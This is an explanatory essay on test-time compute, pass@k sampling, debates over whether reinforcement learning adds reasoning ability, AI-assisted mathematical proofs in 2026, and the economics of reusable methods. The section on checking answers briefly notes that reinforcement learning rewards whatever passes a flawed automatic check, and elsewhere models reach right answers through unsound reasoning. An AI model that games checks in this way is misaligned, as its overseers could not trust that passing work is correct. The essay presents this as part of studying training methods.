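In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 separate attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1 percent in 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27 percent to 57 percent on mathematics problems. On a set of real faults in published software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent in one attempt and 56 percent in 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43 percent in one attempt.

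For many models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly similar number of solved problems. If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once (pass@k) rises from about 10 percent with 100 attempts to nearly 100 percent with 10,000. The total across a test set rises more steadily because the problems have very different success chances, so they go from unsolved to solved at different numbers of attempts.

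None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. If so, the models lacked the methods they needed, and more attempts did not make up for that.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared serial and parallel thinking on 500 competition mathematics problems. They trained one version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers in sequence, and another to judge each step of a solution. Revision worked best on easier questions, where a first answer is often nearly right. Harder questions gained more from separate attempts or a search over many partial solutions, because the model might need a different approach. Choosing the right strategy for each level of difficulty took about a quarter of the compute to match the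 usual method of picking the best of many separate answers. That figure excludes the 2,048 attempts at each question that the researchers used to sort the questions by difficulty.

They also gave the small model enough extra compute to match the total used by a model about 14 times larger, which answered once. The small model did better on questions where it already had some success. On the hardest questions, more thinking helped very little, and the compute was better spent on training a larger model. The models in these three studies are now old, but later work has repeatedly reached the same main conclusion, that extra attempts help most when a model already succeeds occasionally.

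### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less so. In a common version, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is right, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4.

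Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. They compared trained models with their *base models*, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet had the reinforcement learning. Most of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. (For programming and images, the models they started from had already had some further training to follow instructions.)

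The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

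Training can produce this pattern by making a model much better at one problem and worse at another. Suppose a test has two problems, and the table gives each model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts. On problem A, training cuts the average number of attempts from 50 to about 1.1, a 45-fold speed-up. The model now tries the right approach almost every time, though it doesn't write any faster. By the usual definition this is a gain in method, since the same result takes fewer steps, but training need not have added any solution the base model couldn't already find. Aaronson's defence of the faster Einstein relied on a similar skill, knowing where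 to look.

Yue and colleagues think this explains most of what reinforcement learning does. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. They also measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives each token in a text a high probability on average, and found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. This check used only two problems, and low perplexity doesn't mean that the base model would write a particular solution. At a perplexity of 1.2, its chance of writing one exact text of 1,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁷⁹. The argument therefore depends on a vast number of similar texts reaching the same answer.

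### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 project led by Mingjie Liu of Nvidia, is the best-known attempt to show that reinforcement learning can do more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL team suggested earlier experiments had trained in only one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration began. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the team claimed that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

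Wu and colleagues tested the models released with ProRL. Four of the eight researchers, including Liu, had also worked on ProRL. The team gave each model thousands of attempts at most questions and noted which ones it solved at least once. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but it failed on 175 that the base model solved. Chance alone would not usually produce nearly four times as many losses as gains, though it can move a rarely solved question in or out of a model's total.

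Most of the improvement was in reliability. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model succeeded 96 percent of the time with one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model, but both solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts. On a set of puzzles about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model's success rate rose from 28 percent with one attempt to 30 percent with 1,024, while the base model's rose from 4 to 40 percent.

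Training also produced gains. On a few kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts anyone tried. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. This fits the idea that training adds more in fields where the base model was weaker, though losses outnumbered gains there as well.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Pass@k counts a correct guess as a success, so a base model's high score after many attempts may partly reflect luck.

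Wen and colleagues therefore proposed *CoT-Pass@k*, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and had another language model check each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier tests, where the base model found correctly reasoned solutions within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

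Wen and colleagues also explain how a program that checks only answers can encourage sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with chance α and unsound reasoning with a lower chance β. If a fraction c of attempts are sound, the average success rate is cα + (1 − c)β. Sound attempts beat that average by (1 − c)(α − β), and unsound ones fall short by c(α − β). Training favors attempts that beat the average, so sound reasoning becomes more common. Wen and colleagues admit that this can fail if a model has a faulty habit that happens to give right answers. In their training run, many solutions to the easier problems still contained flawed reasoning even after nearly all the answers were right.

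Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a series of tests. Guessing probably explains part of the AIME result, but not all of the results.

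The stricter measure has since become much less useful. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that on newer models it barely differs from ordinary pass@k. Newer models may rarely reach right answers by bad reasoning, or the judging model may approve almost any reasoning that ends in a right answer. In the same audit, a larger token limit raised pass@64 by more than fifty points. Longer chains can therefore help a great deal even when a model already has 64 attempts, although part of the gain may come from letting the model finish.

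### Whether training can add new solutions

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even when its pass@256 score falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its success chance is probably around one in eight, and its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. More training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of approaches the model tries. Most standard training goes to problems like this. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised one-attempt success on two hard tests from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

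Training the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's. Standard training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but made a larger number of others unsolvable. The base model's chance of solving the newly solved problems may have been tiny rather than zero. Even so, raising that chance from, say, one in a million to one in ten would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted the answer.

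Small improvements in reliability can produce jumps of that size. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model's chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the length of the chain. A model that gets one step in twenty wrong, as in the earlier example, completes a hundred steps correctly about once in 170 attempts. A model that gets one step in five wrong does so about once in five billion. A model can therefore start solving a problem it almost never solved before just by becoming more reliable at familiar steps, without any new concept. Nobody can tell from pass@k alone whether a model has gained a new concept or only become more reliable.

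*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reliable solutions. Most of the advantage of the paper's own method came from keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model could solve occasionally. The paper recommends separating three aims of training: to preserve rare solutions, strengthen reliable ones and discover new ones.

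Standard reinforcement learning has particular trouble with discovery because it needs at least one success to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that when every attempt in a group fails, every score in the common version of the training is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. (Chen and colleagues could train on such failures because they gave each wrong attempt a score of −1, which pushes the model away from it.)

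Cai and colleagues instead had a stronger model supply a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model being trained solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256. They trained it on worked solutions to these twenty problems and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

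Learning from worked solutions had also helped in earlier experiments. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of one base model on the same dataset, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation of worked solutions. With one attempt at each Minerva question, the reinforcement learning copy solved 41 percent and the imitation copy solved 36 percent. With 256 attempts, the imitation copy solved more, 67 percent compared with 55 percent.

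These results suggest that method matters more than speed on problems a model almost never solves. A few dozen examples of how to solve such problems can help more than hundreds of further attempts. On problems the model solves once in a hundred attempts, extra attempts can match the effect of training. The studies don't show whether much longer reinforcement learning could find the missing methods by itself. Most of the studies used models with no more than 32 billion parameters, and outside researchers usually can't test the base versions of the largest commercial models.

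### Checking answers and remembering them

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one is right. Brown and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model from Meta. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when they had to choose one answer per problem, either by taking the most common or by using a model that scores answers, the share they got right rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. If the right answer appears in 1 percent of attempts and a particular wrong one in 30 percent, choosing the most common answer will almost certainly give a wrong one, and more attempts make this more certain.

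Programs can check formal proofs reliably, but automatic checks of ordinary software are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in their set of software faults had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness because it rewards whatever passes the check.

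A model may also have read the solution during training. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether Qwen2.5-32B solved some older problems by reasoning or by recall, because they did not know what was in its training data. They relied more on the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended. A new problem can still depend on an old method, as most competition problems do. Snell and colleagues chose competition mathematics partly because they expected extra thinking to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge it needs.

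When a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, those attempts don't count all the steps the solution took, because people had already done much of the work by inventing the methods and writing them down. Similarly, Einstein had done most of his thinking about relativity before 1904. To find out how many attempts a new idea takes, researchers need problems that nobody has solved, such as the open questions in mathematics that AI models have recently begun to answer.

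## Machine discoveries in mathematics, by search and by new ideas

AI systems have settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics since the spring of 2026. Older discoveries by computer are easier to judge, because people know exactly what the computer did.

### Eight hundred processors and a million cases

Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for determining whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way, but those up to 7,825 cannot.

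There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ (about 10²³⁵⁵) ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups. The three researchers had 800 processor cores for about two days. If each core had tested a billion divisions a second, blind search could have covered every way of dividing only about 57 numbers.

They turned the question into a satisfiability problem, with one yes-or-no variable for each number, and combined two kinds of solver. A look-ahead solver picks a number, tries it in each group, and works out what follows. For example, if 3 and 4 are in the same group, 5 must be in the other. The solver splits the problem on the numbers whose placement determines the most others, until it has a million cases. A second solver, of the rule-recording kind that Knuth also programmed, then solves each case.

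Dividing a blind search into a million cases would not have reduced the total work. Almost all the saving came from forced choices and recorded rules. A blind search would have had 2^7,825 possibilities to check, and the cores could cover only about 2^57, so the method had to eliminate the rest. But people had invented the method before the project began, and the computer applied it.

The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, so only another program can check it. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), a second team used 508 days of processor time to rebuild the proof, 871 days to convert it to a more detailed format, and 2,608 days to check it. The check shows only that the formula has no solution, so people still had to make sure that the formula stated Graham's question correctly.

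### Programs that improve by selection

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gives the computer part of the job of finding a method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner describe how it works:

1. The user states the problem and supplies a simple starting program, along with a second program that scores solutions.
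2. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and rewrites parts of them.
3. The scoring program grades each new version.
4. The better versions join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

Levin's universal search uses no knowledge of mathematics and can check only complete programs. AlphaEvolve starts with a model trained on a great deal of mathematics, and its scores reward partial progress. It therefore suits problems where one answer can be slightly better than another, such as packing shapes into a small space, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a statement is true or false.

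AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 4³, or 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 table is a 2 × 2 table of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more when the scheme is applied to blocks within blocks. The number of multiplications for two n × n tables then grows as n to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.792, instead of 2.807. For tables with about a million rows, that saves 19 percent of the multiplications. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications, but it relies on a × b equalling b × a. That is false for blocks, so his method doesn't extend to larger tables in the same way.

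Tao and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best constructions known and improved on several. The rediscoveries are weak evidence of invention, because the language model's training data may have included those constructions. The improvements are stronger evidence, and anyone can check them by running the programs.

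People contributed more than the four steps suggest. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their instructions and scoring programs, because they often discovered hidden constraints only after early runs had produced useless answers. The choice of language model may matter less. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, though its developers already knew which scores were possible.

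### Sixty-eight problems and one budget

In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that companies usually announce their successes and not their failures, and rarely say how much computing or human guidance a success took. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites these complaints and describes a test designed to address them. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose the problems he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026, and these became 68 statements for the test. He required that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

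The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They worked without internet access or human help, but had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each model got one attempt at each problem and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

| | One attempt, $300 limit | Repeated attempts, often with more money |
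|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 each | not tried |

This is the closest anyone has come to the swapping experiments with old and new solvers, but nobody tested one of the four combinations, the weaker models with the larger budget, so we don't know how much money would make up for a weaker model.

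The better model clearly mattered on two of the problems. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, and each attempt cost less than $300. The other four models tried each problem once and failed all eight times. Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. But eight failures don't show that the weaker models could never succeed. If they had a one-in-ten chance on each attempt, they would fail eight times in a row 43 percent of the time. With 22 attempts, costing at most $6,600, they would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

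More money helped Astra too, though not in proportion. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the official run at roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together at over $220,000. Astra was credited with two problems in the official run and five in all. It had also solved one of the other three, problem 1, in the official run, but the testers later excluded that solution because it cost $405, above the $300 limit. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so the testers had charged it at about half the true rate.

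Most of the money went to problems that Astra never solved. Its cheapest solutions to the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, so the rest of the $220,000 was spent largely because nobody knew in advance which five it could solve. Someone choosing a physicist to speed up in 1904 would have faced the same difficulty. Astra made a total of 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and all of them failed, which suggests an average chance of success below about 2 percent per attempt. Some of those problems may be much closer to a solution than others.

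A stronger model then solved problems that extra attempts had failed to solve. By 29 October, Epoch AI's results page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release. At least five of the 12 newly solved problems must be among the 56 that Astra had attempted two to five times. OpenAI has not said how much it spent on its solutions, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the budget.

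Some of Astra's solutions are surprisingly simple. Problem 548, which dates from 1962, is about trees, where a *tree* is a connected network without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of n points joined by more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. With ten points and k = 4, for instance, eleven lines are enough.

Astra's proof, as Adamczewski and Bloom summarise it, counts the same thing in two ways. Put the n points in some order, and pick a later point that a line joins to the first one. If the network has m lines, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this, because each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders and each line has two ends. Astra also shows that, if a certain tree with k points is missing, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. So

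2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more lines than that must contain the tree. Astra found this in one of three attempts, in 20 hours and for $363.

Problem 1 is older. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two selections from them have the same sum. Powers of two always work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős believed that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Bloom found the argument easier to understand after he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

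### OpenAI's claims and what others have checked

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the number of results at 706. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the collection can't be judged as a whole. A Lean proof is reliable if its opening statement matches the problem, but it doesn't necessarily show which ideas were new.

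The release included a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the result "a colossal shock", but he also says the proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with and never managed to combine. If he is right, the model's main contribution was to combine existing ideas.

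OpenAI made its most famous claim a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open question was whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, had offered $1 million for the answer. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force pushes it.

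According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had about 100 AI agents work on the related Euler equations for 50 hours. It then had about 10,000 work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of work by one agent. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so they could build on one another's partial results, unlike a model making separate attempts for pass@k. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to $10 million.

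This attempt differed from earlier ones in more than volume. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model had been in training since late August and was much better at mathematics than Astra. OpenAI had also set it to work on the five other unsolved prize problems, but announced no solution to any of them that day. The same model with a large budget therefore solved one problem in six, the one that mathematicians expected to be solved next.

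People had already done much of the preparatory work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, with help from AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours about prize problems. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before the pair published it. If Buckmaster is right, the two mathematicians deserve some of the credit for knowing where to look.

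The Lean proof runs without errors, and NPR found a consensus among mathematicians that the result is correct. But Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed in October that the Lean proof does not match the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

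The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it has not finished its review. Under its rules, a solution must be in print for two years and be generally accepted before the institute considers it for the prize, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed the stronger result that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Nobody can fully check the proof yet, because they have not released a file of numerical data it depends on.

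Mathematicians have learned little from the OpenAI paper so far. Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve study, told NPR that the OpenAI paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. A badly written proof may still contain a good idea, so his complaint doesn't show that the proof's method is old.

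On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that the number of steps needed to solve a standard form of satisfiability must grow at or above some fixed exponential rate. If the disproof is right, there are methods whose steps grow as slowly as 1.01ⁿ, or more slowly, where n is the number of variables. At 1.01ⁿ, a millionfold speed-up would let a method handle about 1,390 more variables, compared with 20 more at 2ⁿ. The result is theoretical, and the new methods may be too complicated to use.

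OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed on 10 November that the Lean proof addresses the right question. They published the code but not the accompanying 1,147-page explanation, which they don't claim to understand fully.

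### A proof that nobody had read

The full *Riemann hypothesis*, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof.

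Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" the problem would need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing fields. It is too early to say whether the proof contains either. Keating sees "completely different ingredients" from those in the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says he can't yet tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique.

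Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. In his announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he writes that he chose a simple setting where two quite different ideas could be combined, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him, including the right length for a long chain of transformations. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admits that he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out.

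### How to recognise a new idea

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. Three signs suggest that a proof contains a new idea: people use the idea on other problems, it makes proofs shorter, or experts adopt it as a concept of their own. All three can appear long after the proof, and they may take longest when a good idea is in an unreadable paper.

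| Result | Use on other problems | Length of the proof | Experts' view of the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | The solving method, but not the proof | 200 terabytes | People already knew the method |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | A version without complex numbers | A short list of formulas | A better scheme, with no new concept so far |
| Erdős and Sós's conjecture | Too early to say | Very short | "Surprisingly short and elegant" (Bloom) |
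| Navier–Stokes with a force | Too early to say | 166 pages | Hard to extract from the paper |
| Riemann hypothesis | A broader version of the hypothesis | 17 million lines, since cut to 76,000 | Surprisingly wide-ranging, perhaps new |

People have built on AlphaEvolve's results. In June 2025 three French researchers turned its 48-multiplication scheme into one that needs no complex numbers. Tao later published new constructions of *Nikodym sets*, collections of points with special properties involving lines. He wrote the proofs himself but credited AlphaEvolve and another Google system with inspiring the first ideas. Trial and selection can therefore produce an idea that a mathematician finds useful, even if the program cannot explain it.

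The Riemann proof may be the best example of reuse. Alpöge's timeline begins with the "Stepanov determinant", which OpenAI announced on 6 October. The determinant builds on a technique that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. By 16 November, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the broader hypothesis. If his account is accurate, an idea from one company's model became a starting point for a much larger result obtained with another company's.

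The length of a proof is harder to interpret. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, so more than 99 percent of the original code was unnecessary. But even a good proof can be long in Lean if Lean's library lacks the results the proof relies on. OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about the distances between points, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

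The Erdős–Sós proof is clearer evidence of a good method, because a person can follow its main idea in a few lines and mathematicians had missed it for 64 years. This doesn't show that the model used a kind of thinking people lack. Someone with enough time might have tried the same count, and Astra missed it in two attempts out of three.

The physicist Edward Witten makes a similar point about Yang–Mills. OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten sees great complexity in Balaban's programme but no obvious obstacle. He believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. On this view, the machine did more of the kind of work that one person had already shown how to do. Witten sees no such starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

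The Riemann hypothesis may offer a direct comparison. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who attempts a different proof without AI. Masullo says the draft still has gaps. If he can close them, one person will have reached the same result, and Claude may have been only months ahead on this problem.

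## Which thinking is affordable only at scale

The attempts on Erdős's problems cost over $220,000 and produced five proofs, which nobody has to pay for again. A new method also has a *fixed cost*, which its finder pays once, however often people use the result. If finding a method and setting it up costs F, and each use saves s, the method pays for itself only after

number of uses = F ÷ s

Suppose a company spends $1 answering each customer's question, and a method that costs $1 million to develop would cut this to one cent. Each use saves 99 cents, so the method breaks even after about 1.01 million questions.

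| Questions | Total cost without the method | Total cost with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,100 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1.01 million |
| 100 million | $100 million | $2 million |

A company with 10,000 questions is right to ignore the method, but a company with 100 million can use it to pay two cents a question, a fiftieth of what the small company pays. Both companies could have had the same idea and calculated correctly whether to develop it, so the difference in cost doesn't show that the large company has cleverer staff.

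The rule applies to hours as well as dollars. If someone spends eight hours finding the pairing formula, and it cuts a ten-minute sum to one minute, they recover those hours after about 53 sums. If the sum would take 31,700 years without it, they recover them on the first one. So scale can mean one very large task as well as many small ones.

Most searches for a new idea fail, which raises the fixed cost of finding one. If each $1 million project has a one-in-twenty chance of producing the method, a success costs $20 million on average, and the method needs about 20 million uses to pay for itself. A company that can afford only one project will probably get nothing, while one that can afford sixty has a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

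Scale helps much less if the search is blind. With a thousand times more computation, Levin's universal search can find a method only about ten bits longer.

### What cheaper steps do to the rule

Whether cheaper computing lowers the number of uses a method needs depends on what people spend money on and what they use compute for. The next table shows the $1 million method with compute ten times cheaper.

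| What the fixed cost pays for | What each use saves | Uses needed before | Uses needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Compute | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |
| Researchers' wages | Compute | 1.01 million | 10.1 million |
| Compute | Workers' wages | 1.01 million | about 100,000 |

In the top row, both F and s fall tenfold, so the ratio stays the same. The method may still become more attractive, because $100,000 is easier to raise than $1 million and people may use a cheaper service more. In the middle row, cheaper compute weakens the case for the new method, because wasted steps no longer cost much. A programmer who would once have spent a week making a program faster now often leaves it slow. In the bottom row, the search replaces expensive human work with compute, so cheaper compute makes far more searches worthwhile.

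So faster or cheaper machines can discourage some new methods and encourage others. This is another reason speed and method are hard to separate in the history of computing.

### Pins, nails and ideas

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a small workshop where ten men divided pin-making into about eighteen operations and made 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty in a day. By that estimate, each man in the workshop produced at least 240 times as much, which no one could have achieved by moving their hands faster.

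Smith gives three reasons for the gain: people who repeat one task become quicker at it, lose no time changing tasks, and invent machines for it. All three require a large volume of work. Smith calculates that a nail-maker who makes 1,000 nails a day produces 300,000 in a year, but a village in the remote Scottish Highlands could not use even 1,000 in that time. Nobody there could live by making nails or would build a machine for it. Smith concludes that the size of the market limits how far people can divide up their work.

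Paul Romer explained in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) why ideas benefit from scale even more than workshops do. Any number of people can use the same design for a hammer at once, while only one person at a time can use the hammer itself. Economists call goods like the design *nonrival*. A factory owner who builds a second identical factory and hires as many workers again can double output using the same design. If the owner also improves the design, output more than doubles.

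If rivals can copy the one-cent method as soon as it exists, competition pushes the price of an answer towards one cent, and the developer never recovers the $1 million spent on the design. A single company may therefore have no reason to pay for a method, even when its total benefit to everyone justifies the cost. Romer argues that inventors need some control over their ideas, through patents or secrecy, so that they can charge more than each use costs.

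Romer's model implies that an economy with more researchers grows faster. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950, while growth had not sped up. His evidence is consistent with the break-even rule, since a larger market still pays for more expensive ideas, but it suggests that ideas also became harder to find, so F rose along with the number of uses.

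### Train once, run many copies

*Train once deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2025) applies the argument about reuse to AI models. A school has to teach every student separately, but a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Companies often train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

Let T be the compute that goes into training a model and I the compute that goes into running it. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions. Twice as many copies of a model produce twice the output, and a developer can keep output the same by spending ten times less on training and 10ᶜ times more on running. Together these give

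output = constant × I × Tᶜ

They estimate that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. With ten times the training compute, the Hex programs described earlier needed only a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, which implies a c of about 1.2. If c is 1, doubling either the running compute or the training compute doubles output, so a company that doubles both gets four times the output for twice the compute.

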